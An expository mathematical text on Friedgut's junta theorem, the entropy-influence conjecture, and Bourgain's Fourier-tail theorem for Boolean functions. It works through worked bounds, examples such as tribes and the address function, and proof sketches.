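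Now take the sets that have at most k variables and include some variable outside J. For each i outside J, the hypercontractive inequality for derivatives gives

Σ 3^(−(|S|−1)) f̂(S)² ≤ Inf_i^(3/2), summed over the sets S that contain i.

If S has at most k variables, the damping factor is at least 3^(−(k−1)). The weight on the sets of at most k variables that contain i is therefore at most 3^(k−1)·Inf_i^(3/2). Since i is outside J, its influence is below τ, and so Inf_i^(3/2) ≤ √τ·Inf_i. Adding this up over all variables outside J gives a total of at most

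3^(k−1)·√τ·I.

It remains to choose τ so that this equals ε. That means √τ = ε/(3^(k−1)·I), or

τ = 9ε² / (I²·9^(I/ε)).

With this choice W ≤ ε + ε = 2ε. The function g that takes the sign of m, the average of f given the variables in J, has error at most ε. The number of variables is

|J| ≤ I/τ = I³·9^(I/ε) / (9ε²),

which is of the form 2^(O(I/ε)) when I is at least 1. For smaller I the same form holds, because the factor I³/ε² is at most (I/ε)³. This completes the proof.

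We can check the formula with I = 1 and ε = 1/4. The cut is at k = 4, and the threshold is √τ = (1/4)/27 = 1/108. Sets of more than four variables have weight at most 1/4. Sets of at most four variables that include a variable outside J have weight at most 27 · (1/108) · 1 = 1/4. The total is at most 1/2, so the error is at most 1/4. J has at most 108² = 11,664 variables, which matches the formula's value of 9⁴/(9/16).

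The sum of the ignored influences could still be close to 1 in this example. The proof shows only that the corresponding weight is small, because each unit of weight on a product of many variables counts many times towards the influences.

The theorem also implies a version of KKL. Any constant function disagrees with a balanced function on half the inputs, so for any ε below 1/2, J cannot be empty, and some variable has influence at least τ. The constants are worse than in the direct proof.

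### How many variables does the theorem allow?

The exponent in the bound depends on details of the argument. Rothvoss also takes the sign of m, but bounds the error by W instead of W/2. The cut must then be at 2I/ε, and the bound becomes about 4I³·81^(I/ε)/ε². At I = 1 and ε = 0.1, this factor of two in the error estimate raises the bound by eleven orders of magnitude, from the 3.9 × 10¹⁰ variables in the proof above to 4.9 × 10²¹. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) uses a different threshold for J, which amounts to a base of about 10.1 instead of 9. Hatami remarks that the amount of noise in the hypercontractive step is also fairly arbitrary, and that a better choice changes only the constant in the exponent.

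Falik and Samorodnitsky get a much smaller junta from the log-Sobolev inequality. List the variables in J first and then the others, and reveal them in that order. Each new variable xᵢ changes the average of f given everything revealed so far by some amount dᵢ. The averages of dᵢ² over the variables outside J add up to W. Applying the log-Sobolev inequality to each dᵢ, and combining the results by convexity, gives

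I ≥ (W/2)·ln(W / Σ Inf_i²), with the sum over the variables outside J.

If those influences are all below τ, their squares add up to at most τI. Now choose τ = (2ε/I)·e^(−I/ε). If W were larger than 2ε, the right side would be larger than ε·ln(e^(I/ε)), which is I, and this is impossible. So W is at most 2ε, the error is at most ε, and

|J| ≤ I/τ = I²·e^(I/ε) / (2ε).

The base of the exponential has fallen from 9 to e. According to Falik and Samorodnitsky, the exponent in Friedgut's original estimate was four times as large as theirs.

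| Total influence I | Error ε | Cut level k = I/ε | Variables, by the proof above | Variables, by the log-Sobolev argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 11,664 | 109 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 110,132 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 6.1 × 10⁸ | 23,847 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 0.25 | 12 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2.9 × 10⁶ |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |

These are upper bounds on the number of variables, and a particular function may need far fewer. For example, the function f(x) = x₁ has I = 1 and is a 1-junta.

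But these guarantees are weak. A balanced function has total influence at least 1, so at 10% error the first proof's bound on the junta's size is never below 3.9 × 10¹⁰ variables. That bound is useless for a balanced function of ten million variables, which depends on at most ten million variables anyway. The log-Sobolev argument does a little better. At 10% error and ten million variables, it gives a junta on fewer than all the variables if the total influence is below about 1.38.

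As a rule of thumb, Rothvoss says the theorem is nontrivial only when the total influence I is at most about ε·log n. This is very restrictive because the logarithm grows so slowly. Squaring the number of variables, from ten million to a hundred trillion, only doubles the total influence the theorem can handle.

Better constants would change these limits but not remove the exponential dependence on I/ε. According to *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009), Friedgut gave a family of functions that need at least 2^(cI/ε) variables, for some constant c > 0.

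Mathematicians who use the theorem often don't need to know the constant. *Small Influential Coalitions* turns a function of continuous inputs into one of fair bits, applies the theorem with an unspecified constant c₀ in the exponent, and translates the bits back. This works as long as the number of bits in the junta does not grow with n. But anyone who wants to know whether a given function reduces to, say, twenty variables needs the constant's value.

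### What the junta does with its variables

Friedgut's theorem gives a set J of variables but hardly restricts how g combines them. An unrestricted Boolean function of the variables in J has a truth table with 2^|J| rows. That is 1,048,576 rows for 20 variables and about 6.5 × 10³² for 109, the smallest number of variables in the table above.

The proof also shows that all but 2ε of the weight lies on sets that are inside J and have at most k variables. We can keep only those terms of the Fourier expansion and take the sign of the resulting polynomial. Wherever the sign is wrong, the polynomial differs from f by at least 1, so the error is at most 2ε. This is twice the bound for g, but the description is much shorter. For I = 1 and ε = 0.1, with the J from the first proof, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁹ products of at most ten variables, while the number of rows in the full table has more than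 eleven billion digits. Both descriptions are too long to use in practice, but the difference matters in theory.

Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, uses this gap to learn a function from examples. The functions take values between 0 and 1 and are monotone, meaning that switching an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. The influence of a variable is then the average output when the variable is 1 minus the average output when it is 0, which is easy to estimate from data. The method uses half the examples to find the influential variables and the other half to estimate the coefficients of products of a few of them. The number of coefficients grows exponentially in k², while the table size grows doubly exponentially in k.

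Although a function of bounded total influence is close to a junta, a learner may need an enormous number of examples to find a good approximation. With N noisy examples, Biau bounds the average squared error by a constant times I/√(log N). Halving that bound requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 10⁶ to 10²⁴. Biau also proves that when there are enough variables and I is small compared with √(log N), every method has a worst-case error of at least a constant times I²/(log N)^(3/2).

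A conjecture of Friedgut and Kalai from 1996 would shorten the description further. By the theorem with ε = 1/4, at least half the weight of f lies on subsets of J with at most 4I variables. There are at most e^(O(I²)) of these unless I is close to zero, so, as *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions* observes, some Fourier coefficient has size at least e^(−cI²) for a constant c. The **entropy-influence conjecture** is that

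Σ f̂(S)²·log(1/|f̂(S)|) ≤ c·I

for some constant c and every Boolean function. The left side is an average of log(1/|f̂(S)|), with the weights as probabilities. If the conjecture holds, some coefficient has size at least e^(−cI), and all but ε of the weight lies on at most e^(2cI/ε) sets. The theorem alone gives a number of sets whose logarithm is of order (I/ε)². Friedgut listed the conjecture as open in 2022.

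### Rare outputs and rare exceptions

If a function is on for less than a fraction ε of inputs, it is ε-close to the constant "off". The theorem then holds with an empty list of variables, and we learn nothing from it about which inputs turn the function on. *On the structure of subsets of the discrete cube* (2016) therefore describes Friedgut's result as a structure theorem for sets whose share of the cube is bounded away from 0 and 1.

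A smaller ε avoids this problem, but it makes the bound on the number of variables much larger. Suppose f is on for a fraction α of inputs, and we want error at most α/10. By Harper's inequality, I is at least 2α·log₂(1/α), so the exponent I/ε is at least 20·log₂(1/α). Even in the log-Sobolev version, the factor e^(I/ε) is then at least (1/α)^28.8.

The log-Sobolev bound can greatly overestimate the number of variables needed. The AND of seven variables is true for one input in 128 and has total influence I = 7/64. For an error of ε = 1/1280, the exponent I/ε is 140 and the bound is about 5 × 10⁶¹ variables, although the function depends on only seven.

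A balanced function can have the same problem if it follows a simple rule with rare exceptions. Let f equal x₁, except that it equals −x₁ when x₂, …, x₁₁ are all on. Each of those ten variables has influence 1/512, and the total influence is about 1.02. Since x₁ agrees with f on all but one input in 1,024, x₁ alone is a correct junta for any ε above 0.1%, but it is wrong on every input where the exception applies.

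## How many variables can the approximation need?

The log-Sobolev version of Friedgut's theorem bounds the size of the junta by about e^(I/ε) variables. The examples so far needed far fewer, but some functions need exponentially many in I. A tribes function of 14.5 million variables has a total influence of 13.9, yet any approximation with 10% error must use more than 10 million of them.

### What a set of variables reveals about tribes

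The balanced tribes function splits its variables into s ≈ 2^w·ln 2 groups of w and outputs 1 when every variable in at least one group is on. Suppose we see only the variables in a set J, and t_j of them lie in group j. Let q_j be the conditional probability, given what we see, that group j is entirely on. If any of the t_j seen variables is off, q_j = 0. If they are all on, which happens with probability 2^(−t_j), then q_j = 2^(−(w−t_j)).

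The sum of the q_j is the conditional hit rate, the number of complete groups we should expect after seeing J. Its average is s·2^(−w) ≈ 0.69 for every J, so J helps only if the rate varies. The average of q_j² is 2^(−t_j)·2^(−2(w−t_j)) = 2^(t_j−2w), and the groups are independent, so the variance of the hit rate is

V = Σ (2^(t_j) − 1)·2^(−2w), or about Σ 2^(t_j−2w).

Each extra visible variable in a group roughly doubles that group's contribution, so most of the contribution comes from the last few variables. With w = 20, a group with ten visible variables contributes about a thousandth as much as a fully visible one.

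To turn V into an error, let m again be the average of f given the variables in J. The output is off with conditional probability Π(1 − q_j). Squaring this product and averaging it one group at a time gives E[m²] ≈ e^V − 1. The best guess from J has error E[(1 − |m|)/2], and E|m| is at most √E[m²], so

error ≥ ½·(1 − √(e^V − 1)).

With w = 20, someone who sees ten variables from every group knows 7.3 million bits. But V is only about 0.0007, so their best guess is still wrong at least 48.7% of the time. Even seeing 19 of the 20 variables in every group leaves an error of 25%. With probability 1/4, every group has a visible variable that is off, so the output is off. Otherwise the best guess is "on". This guess is wrong if some group has all 19 visible variables on but no group has all 20 on, which has probability 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

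For a given size of J, V is largest when J consists of complete groups, because 2^t is convex in t. If J contains a fraction θ of all the variables, this maximum is about θ·ln 2, so no choice of J can have an error below ½·(1 − √(2^θ − 1)). The table compares this bound with 2^(−θ) − ½, the error when J consists of complete groups.

| Share of variables in J | Error is at least | Error with complete groups |
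|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28% | 34% |
| 50% | 18% | 21% |
| 75% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

Approximating the function with 10% error requires at least 71% of its variables, and 74% are enough. Since I ≈ w·ln 2, the number of variables is n ≈ I·e^I, so the junta needs at least 0.71·I·e^I variables. The exponential dependence on I is therefore unavoidable at a fixed error.

### Tribes on a small subcube

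The exponent must also grow as the allowed error ε shrinks. To show this, we can put the tribes function on a small part of the cube, where it adds little to the total influence.

Add r new variables, the switches. Let f be off unless all the switches are on, in which case f is the tribes function of the other variables. The switches are all on for a fraction μ = 2^(−r) of inputs. Each tribes variable now has μ times its old influence. A switch matters when the other switches are on and the tribes function is on, which has probability 2μ·½ = μ. The total influence is therefore

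I = μ·(w·ln 2 + r).

An approximation with error ε can be wrong on at most a fraction ε/μ of the subcube where the switches are on. If ε = μ/10, it must have an error of at most 10% there, so it needs at least 71% of the tribes variables. That is at least

0.71·(I/μ − r)·e^(I/μ − r)

variables, and I/μ = I/(10ε). When I/ε is large compared with log(1/ε), this is exponential in I/ε, as in the theorem. The factor of 10 can be replaced by any number above 2, because an error slightly below 50% on the subcube still requires a fixed fraction of the tribes variables.

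For example, with three switches and groups of 20, the total influence is about 2.1. An approximation with 1.25% error needs 10.4 million variables, and one with 5% error still needs about 820,000.

This f is on for only one input in sixteen, but it becomes balanced if, whenever some switch is off, it equals a new variable x₀ instead of staying off. The total influence rises to just under 3, and the lower bounds stay the same because x₀ is irrelevant on the subcube where all switches are on. So approximating a balanced function can require ten million variables even when, on an average input, fewer than three of its variables would each change the output if flipped.

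### The address function

In tribes, every variable has the same tiny influence. The **address function** needs a long list of variables for a different reason. It has 20 address bits, which encode a number from 0 to 1,048,575, and 1,048,576 data bits. It outputs the data bit with that number.

A data bit matters only when the address selects it, so its influence is 2^(−20), and the data bits together contribute 1 to the total influence. Flipping an address bit selects a different data bit, whose value differs from that of the original with probability 1/2, so each address bit has influence 1/2. The total influence is 20·½ + 1 = 11.

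Anyone can compute the output for a given input by reading 21 variables: the address and the selected data bit. But different inputs select different data bits. If J contains all the address bits and M data bits, then we know the output when J contains the selected bit and must guess otherwise, so the error is

½·(1 − M/2²⁰).

For an error of 10%, M must be at least 838,861.

Leaving out address bits does not help. The condition that the address equals a is a product of 20 factors of the form (1 ± xᵢ)/2. Multiplying out these products gives a Fourier expansion with one term for each choice of a data bit and a set of address bits, for a total of 2⁴⁰ terms, each with weight 2^(−40). If J lacks an address bit, at least half of these terms involve a variable outside J, so E[m²] ≤ 1/2 and the error is at least 14.6%.

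Ranking variables by influence works badly here. The 20 address bits rank far above the rest and account for 10 of the 11 units of total influence, but the best guess from them alone is wrong half the time, because they select a data bit without determining its value. Adding a thousand data bits lowers the error from 50% to 49.95%.

The address function with k address bits has total influence I = k/2 + 1 and 2^k = 4^(I−1) data bits, so the number of variables needed grows faster with I than it does for tribes. Putting the address function on a small subcube, as with tribes, gives functions that need about b^(I/ε) variables, up to factors polynomial in ε, for any b below 2. The log-Sobolev argument gives an upper bound with base e, so the best possible base in Friedgut's theorem is between 2 and e. Better proofs therefore can't make the bound much more useful for a function about which we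 know only I.

### The logarithmic barrier

Once I exceeds about ε·ln n, the bound on the number of variables in Friedgut's theorem can exceed n. The KKL theorem becomes uninformative in the same range, because the influence it guarantees, e^(−O(I)), is smaller than the average influence, I/n. Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?*, call this a well-known barrier and note that both theorems become trivial when I is, for example, 100·log n.

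The barrier would remain even with better proofs. Tribes has total influence a little below ln n, the address function has about ½·log₂ n + 1, and no small junta is close to either. Beyond the barrier we therefore need either an extra assumption or a different kind of conclusion.

Jean Bourgain and Gil Kalai used symmetry as the extra assumption. Suppose f stays the same under a group of permutations of its variables. The sets to which these permutations carry a set S of variables form the orbit of S, and f has the same Fourier coefficient on all of them. The squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so if the orbit is large, each coefficient in it must be small. Bourgain and Kalai proved that when the orbits of small sets grow fast enough with the size of the sets, the total influence must be much larger than log n.

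Graph properties have such symmetry. In a graph with v vertices, a set of d edges touches at least about √(2d) vertices, so renaming the vertices produces at least e^(√(2d)·log v) different sets, up to lower-order terms in the exponent. For graph properties that are neither rare nor nearly certain, Bourgain and Kalai's theorem then gives a lower bound of order (log v)^(2−δ) on the total influence for every δ > 0, whereas the KKL theorem gives only order log v.

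Kelman and colleagues improved this to (log v)²/(log log v)². They first proved a result that needs no symmetry. For a balanced f, there is a nonempty set S of at most O(I) variables with

|f̂(S)| ≥ 2^(−C·|S|·log(1 + I)),

where C is a constant. For a graph property, the size of the orbit also bounds this coefficient from above. If S has d edges, comparing the two bounds shows that √d·log(1 + I) is at least a constant times log v. Since d is at most O(I), the lower bound on I follows.

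The bound is nearly the best possible. One example is the question of whether a random graph on v vertices contains a clique of k vertices, meaning k vertices that are all joined to each other. For suitable v and k ≈ 2·log₂ v, the probability that it does is not close to 0 or 1. When the graph has such a clique, removing an edge can change the answer only if it is one of the clique's k(k − 1)/2 edges. Every edge of the cube that joins a "yes" to a "no" has exactly one "yes" end, so the total influence is at most k(k − 1), or about 4·(log₂ v)².

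Symmetry is a strong requirement, and some natural functions lack it. Kelman and colleagues mention percolation on a three-dimensional grid, where the function indicates whether open sites connect opposite sides of a box. Kalai had asked whether a weaker regularity condition could replace symmetry in problems like this one.

### Counting coefficients instead of variables

A different kind of conclusion would be that f has nearly all its Fourier weight on few products of variables, even if those products involve many variables in total. The **Fourier entropy** measures how widely the weight is spread:

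H = Σ f̂(S)²·log₂(1/f̂(S)²).

H is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify a set S drawn with probability equal to its weight. The entropy-influence conjecture, from Friedgut and Kalai's *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold* (1996), is that there is a constant C such that H ≤ C·I for every Boolean function.

| Function | Total influence I | Entropy H, in bits | H/I |
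|---|---|---|---|
| parity of n bits | n | 0 | 0 |
| three-bit majority | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| AND of two bits | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| address function, 20 address bits | 11 | 40 | 3.6 |
| tribes, groups of 20 | 13.9 | 55.5 | 4.0 |

Parity depends on every variable but has a single Fourier term, so its entropy is zero. *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, 2026) cites constructions by Rani Hod showing that C must be greater than 6.45, even for monotone functions.

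A bound on H limits the number of coefficients that carry most of the weight. By Markov's inequality, the sets with f̂(S)² below 2^(−H/ε) have total weight at most ε. Each of the other sets has weight at least 2^(−H/ε), so there are at most 2^(H/ε) of them. Under the conjecture, 2^(O(I/ε)) coefficients therefore carry all but ε of the weight, while Friedgut's theorem gives a bound of 2^(O(I²/ε²)).

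For tribes with groups of 20, about 93% of the weight lies on the 2.9 × 10²³ sets that touch only one or two groups. The tail bound guarantees only that 90% of the weight lies on products of at most 138 variables. With 14.5 million variables, there are more than 10⁷⁵⁰ such products.

The conjecture would also imply the KKL theorem. A balanced function has no weight on the empty set, so some nonempty S would have weight at least 2^(−C·I), and every variable in S would have at least that much influence. For monotone functions, the KKL theorem in turn implies a weaker form of the conjecture. Flipping a variable of a monotone function from −1 to 1 can change the output in only one direction, so f̂({i}) = Inf_i. The KKL theorem then guarantees a coefficient of size e^(−O(I)) for a balanced f. But one large coefficient does not determine how the rest of the weight is spread, and *Further Evidence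 Towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (González, MacManus and Pereyra, 2026) lists the full conjecture as unproved for monotone functions.

Kelman and colleagues came close to the conjectured number of coefficients. They showed that for functions with variance bounded away from zero, and for any fixed ε, 2^(O(I·log I)) coefficients carry all but ε of the weight. When I = log n, the bound is n^(O(log n)) from Friedgut's theorem and n^(O(log log n)) from theirs, and it would be a fixed power of n under the conjecture.

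### What a short list of coefficients is good for

An algorithm can learn a function by estimating its large Fourier coefficients, even if the function depends on all n variables. Suppose the algorithm can query f at inputs of its choice, and f is equal or just close to a function of total influence at most I. Kelman and colleagues deduce that the algorithm can find a nearly optimal approximation in time 2^(O(I·log I)) times a polynomial in n. The running time is polynomial in n for I up to about log n/log log n.

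The missing factor of log log n matters for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of ANDs. A DNF with t terms has total influence O(log t), so one with polynomially many terms can have total influence of order log n, just beyond the algorithm's range. Yishay Mansour conjectured in 1995 that t^(O(log(1/ε))) coefficients carry all but ε of the weight of a t-term DNF. For any fixed ε, the entropy-influence conjecture would imply that polynomially many coefficients suffice, and Paraashar and Saurabh note that this would be enough for a polynomial-time learning algorithm.

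Biau's method for monotone functions needs only random examples. Ignoring products of more than k variables causes an error of order I/k, and N examples are enough to estimate the remaining e^(O(k²)) coefficients if k is of order √(log N). Substituting this k gives the error bound of order I/√(log N).

If the learner had to estimate the junta's full table instead, k could grow only like log log N rather than √(log N). The difference is small at realistic sample sizes. For a million examples, ignoring constants, √(ln N) is 3.7 and ln ln N is 2.6.

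Biau's bound depends only weakly on the total number of variables, which can be nearly exponential in N. Without the assumption on influence, the corresponding problem for monotone functions of d continuous inputs has an error of order N^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, which is too large to be useful once d exceeds log N.

Biau's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order log N for fixed I, partly because they come from different kinds of function. The upper bound is largest for functions that are almost two-valued, while the lower bound uses functions whose output changes only slightly when an input flips. If we measure influence by the average squared change and limit its total to B, the upper bound becomes B/√(log N) and the lower bound becomes B/log N where both apply, so they differ by a factor of only √(log N).

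### Progress on the conjecture

The conjecture does not extend to real-valued functions. González and colleagues give a counterexample with coefficient 1/√n on each single variable and 0 on everything else. Its total influence is 1, but its entropy is log₂ n.

In 2025 Xiao Han proved an entropy bound that has an extra term for variables of small influence. Li and Han (2025), in *Strengthening Han's Fourier Entropy-Influence Inequality via an Information-Theoretic Proof*, where the second author is Guangyue Han, lowered the constant in front of I from about 4.4 to 1. With entropy measured in natural logarithms, the inequality is

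H ≤ I + Σ Inf_i·ln(1/Inf_i).

The short proof considers a random set drawn according to the weights, which contains variable i with probability Inf_i. The set is determined by a yes/no answer for each variable, namely whether the variable belongs to it, so its entropy is at most the sum of the entropies of these answers. An answer that is "yes" with probability p has entropy at most p + p·ln(1/p), and summing over the variables gives the inequality. Shmalo (2026), in *Fourier Entropy of Threshold Functions and Their Compositions*, notes that Keller, Mossel and Schlank had obtained a bound of this kind earlier.

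For the address function, the inequality gives 46 bits, close to the true value of 40. For tribes with groups of 20, it gives 297 bits, while the true value is 55.5, because every variable has influence of about e^(−I) and the extra term is about I². Li and Han's proof also works for real-valued functions, including the counterexample above, where the extra term is ln n and the inequality is nearly exact. Any proof that removes the extra term must therefore use the fact that a Boolean function takes only two values.

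O'Donnell, Wright and Zhou, in *The Fourier Entropy–Influence Conjecture for certain classes of Boolean functions*, proved the conjecture for symmetric functions, such as majority, and for decision trees that read each variable at most once. González and colleagues try to prove it by induction. Fixing a variable x_m to 1 or −1 splits f into two functions, and I is the average of their total influences plus Inf_m. The conjecture would follow if we could always find a variable for which H exceeds the average entropy of the two functions by at most K·Inf_m, with K a constant. They do this for several new classes. The choice of variable matters, because for one of their families a stronger inequality that would be enough for the induction step fails for every constant if we split on one variable but holds with constant 38 if we split on another.

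Shmalo proved the conjecture, with a constant below 8.937, for all linear threshold functions. These functions compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a fixed number, and majority is the case of equal weights. The proof relabels inputs to make all the weights nonnegative, then puts the weights in decreasing order. Suppose variable i decides the output at some input. If we turn on a heavier variable that was off, the sum is large enough without i, and i no longer matters. So, with the lighter variables fixed, we can't get from one setting at which i matters to another just by turning on heavier variables. Sperner's theorem then implies that i matters in at most a fraction 1/√(q + 1) of the settings of the q heavier variables.

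Randomly changing a few heavier variables therefore usually stops i from mattering. In Fourier terms, a random set that contains i usually also contains many of the heavier variables. Such a set has a short description because its members are not scattered thinly along the list of weights. The argument extends to any Boolean function of m threshold functions, with constant 11.238 + 3.4·log₂ m, or about 45 when m = 1000. Shmalo also proves a constant bound for address functions.

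Paraashar and Saurabh show that the entropy satisfies H = O(q) if a randomised procedure reads at most q variables and computes f correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The address function has q ≤ 21, so this bound is of the right order. But for the AND of n variables, q is of order n, while I and H are both nearly zero.

Another of their bounds handles this case. The inputs that turn f on can be split into disjoint subcubes, each defined by fixing some of the variables. For any such split, the entropy is at most a constant times a sum over the subcubes, where each subcube contributes its number of fixed variables times the fraction of inputs it covers. For AND there is one subcube, with n fixed variables, so the sum is n·2^(−n), exactly half the total influence. The terms of a general DNF can overlap, however, so this bound does not settle Mansour's conjecture.

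In November 2026 Paraashar and Saurabh still presented the entropy-influence conjecture as open. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of results that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by early October, has entries on the average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions and on influence in graph properties, but none on this conjecture. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), Kalai reports that on 24 November OpenAI released papers that settle two other problems he had posed for online collaboration. The papers disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about the diameters of polytopes, and prove the sunflower conjecture of Erdős and Rado, about families of sets.

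## Can the assumption be weaker than small total influence?

Total influence is an average over inputs, so a few extreme inputs can make it large. Let f equal x₁, except that when ten other variables (the switches) are all on, f equals the parity of a further million variables. The switches are all on for one input in 1,024, and on those inputs flipping any one of the million variables changes the output. The total influence is therefore about 978. For an approximation with 10% error, the log-Sobolev version of Friedgut's theorem gives a bound of more than e^9,700 variables, yet x₁ alone differs from f on one input in 2,048.

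In this function's Fourier expansion, all but 1/1024 of the weight lies on products of at most 11 variables, and the rest lies on products of at least a million. Total influence multiplies the weight on each product by its number of variables, so the remainder counts at least a million times towards the total influence but only once towards the Fourier tail beyond 11. A theorem that assumes only a small tail would therefore cover this function however many variables the parity has.

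### Bourgain's theorem

Jean Bourgain proved such a theorem in *On the distribution of the Fourier spectrum of Boolean functions* (2002). Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, state it in the following form. For every ε > 0 and η > 0 there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all k and n, every Boolean function of n variables with

Fourier tail beyond k < c·k^(−1/2−η)

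is ε-close to a junta on at most k·10^k variables. The constant c depends on ε and η but not on k, n or the function.

Bourgain's own version, as Overman presents it in *Undergraduate Thesis on Bourgain's Junta Theorem*, is about small coefficients. For a fixed γ, if the coefficients smaller than γ·4^(−k²) have total weight above γ², the tail must be at least of order k^(−1/2−η). If they have less weight, the remaining coefficients number at most 16^(k²)/γ², because their squares add up to at most 1. Those on sets of at most k variables involve at most k·16^(k²)/γ² variables, which already gives a junta. The proof gives a much smaller junta size, k·10^k.

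The junta's size must grow exponentially in k. The address function with k − 1 address bits has no weight on products of more than k variables, but an approximation with 10% error must depend on 80% of its 2^(k−1) data bits.

Kindler, Kirshner and O'Donnell (2018), in *Gaussian noise sensitivity and Fourier tails*, removed the η from the exponent, so a tail below a small constant times 1/√k is enough. They also simplified Bourgain's argument, but the simpler version needs the tail to be smaller by a logarithmic factor. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) states how this version depends on ε. If the products of k or more variables have total weight at most ε/(C·√k·(log k)^1.5), then f is ε-close to a junta on at most (k/ε)^(Ck) variables, where C is a constant.

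These theorems also apply to functions of small total influence, but they give larger juntas. The tail beyond k is at most I/k, which is less than ε/√k once k exceeds (I/ε)². The junta's size is then exponential in (I/ε)², up to logarithmic factors, whereas the exponent in Friedgut's theorem is only of order I/ε.

### Noise sensitivity

We can restate the condition on the tail without Fourier coefficients. Let y be a copy of a random input x in which each bit flips independently with probability δ. The **noise sensitivity** NS_δ(f) is the probability that f(x) and f(y) differ. The average of x_S y_S is (1 − 2δ)^|S|, so

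NS_δ(f) = ½·Σ (1 − (1 − 2δ)^|S|)·f̂(S)².

Take δ = 1/(2k). For a set of more than k variables, (1 − 1/k)^|S| is below 1/e, so the set contributes at least 0.316 times its weight. Hence

Fourier tail beyond k ≤ 3.17·NS_δ(f), with δ = 1/(2k).

Low noise sensitivity therefore implies a small tail. In the other direction, NS_δ(f) is at most δk plus half the tail beyond k.

*On the Distribution of the Fourier Spectrum of Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2018) states Bourgain's theorem in terms of noise sensitivity. If NS_δ(f) is at most (ε√δ)^(1+o(1)), then f is ε-close to a junta on 2^(O(1/δ)) · poly(1/ε) variables.

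Flipping the bits one at a time shows that NS_δ(f) ≤ δ·I, so when the total influence I is bounded, noise sensitivity is at most a constant times δ. Bourgain's condition requires only that noise sensitivity be somewhat below √δ, which is much larger than δ when δ is small.

| Function | Total influence | Noise sensitivity at δ = 1% | At δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| x₁ with the parity exception | 978 | 1.05% | 0.06% |
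| tribes, groups of 20 | 13.9 | 11.9% | 0.14% |
| majority, very many variables | grows like √n | 6.4% | 0.64% |

Noise sensitivity is also easy to test, because each trial needs only two evaluations of f. Kindler and Safra describe how Subhash Khot used this in 2002 to prove that certain problems are hard even to solve approximately. In such proofs, a checker reads a few bits of a long string that is supposed to be the truth table of a single variable xᵢ, and compares the values at two nearby inputs. If a string usually passes, its function has low noise sensitivity, so by Bourgain's theorem the function is close to a junta. The junta's variables are a short list of candidates for i.

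### Where the square root comes from

Bourgain's proof assumes that f is not close to a small junta and derives a lower bound on h, the tail beyond k. The outline below follows Overman's account, with ±1 outputs, and ignores constants and most logarithmic factors.

1. Let J contain each variable i for which the sets of at most k variables that include i have total weight above 10^(−k). Summed over all variables, these weights are at most k, so J has at most k·10^k members. If f is not ε-close to a junta on J, the sets with a variable outside J have weight above 2ε. We may assume that h is below ε, so more than ε of this weight is on sets of at most k variables.

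2. Group these sets by how many variables they have outside J, in ranges from r to 2r, where r is a power of 2. Pick one range, and let ρ be its weight. Let R be a random selection of the variables outside J, each chosen with probability of order 1/r. A set in the range then contains exactly one member of R with at least a constant probability. Now fix every variable outside R at random. On average, the restricted function has weight of order ρ on single variables, as in the proof of KKL by random restriction.

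3. Choose a random fraction δ of the variables in R, and let g be the restricted function minus its average over those variables. Where that average is m, f is 1 with probability (1 + m)/2 and −1 otherwise, so E|g| and E[g²] both equal 1 − m². The chosen variables carry about a fraction δ of the weight on single variables. By hypercontractivity, E|g| is at least about the square root of the weight they carry, so E[g²] is at least about √δ·ρ.

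4. E[g²] is also the weight on sets that contain a chosen variable. A set with q variables outside J contains a chosen one with probability at most of order δq/r. Let B be the sum of q times the weight, over all sets of at most k variables. Since the tail contributes at most h,

 √δ·ρ ≤ δB/r + h.

5. It remains to choose the range and δ. If B ≤ √k, take the heaviest of the roughly log₂ k ranges, so that ρ is at least of order 1/log k. With √δ = ρr/(2B), the inequality gives h ≥ ρ²r/(4B), which is about 1/√k or more. If B > √k, some range has ρr ≥ B/log k. Since r is at most k, its weight ρ is itself at least about 1/√k, and a δ that is only logarithmically small leaves h of about that size.

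When B is large, the error terms omitted from this outline become important. Bourgain controls them by applying the hypercontractive inequality with a different exponent, which is why the theorem has the extra factor k^(−η).

The inequality in step 3 fails if one variable carries most of the weight. For f = x₁, choosing a fraction δ of the variables usually misses x₁, so the average of E[g²] is δ instead of √δ. Removing J rules this out. The cutoff 10^(−k) is small enough because estimating fourth powers of products of k variables introduces a factor of 3^k, and the cutoff contributes a factor of 10^(−k/2), which more than cancels it because √10 is slightly more than 3.

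Step 3 also needs the function to take only two values. If its output can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the threshold on the tail drops to roughly e^(−k²). Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues (2006) proved this, up to a factor of log k in the exponent, in *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube*.

Kindler, Kirshner and O'Donnell found a geometric reason for the square root. They replace the bits with independent Gaussian variables and consider a set that contains a random point with probability 1/2. They then rotate a random point X into an independent random point Z in ℓ equal steps of 90°/ℓ. With probability 1/2, exactly one of X and Z is in the set, and then at least one step crosses the boundary. All the steps have the same distribution, so each crosses with probability at least 1/(2ℓ).

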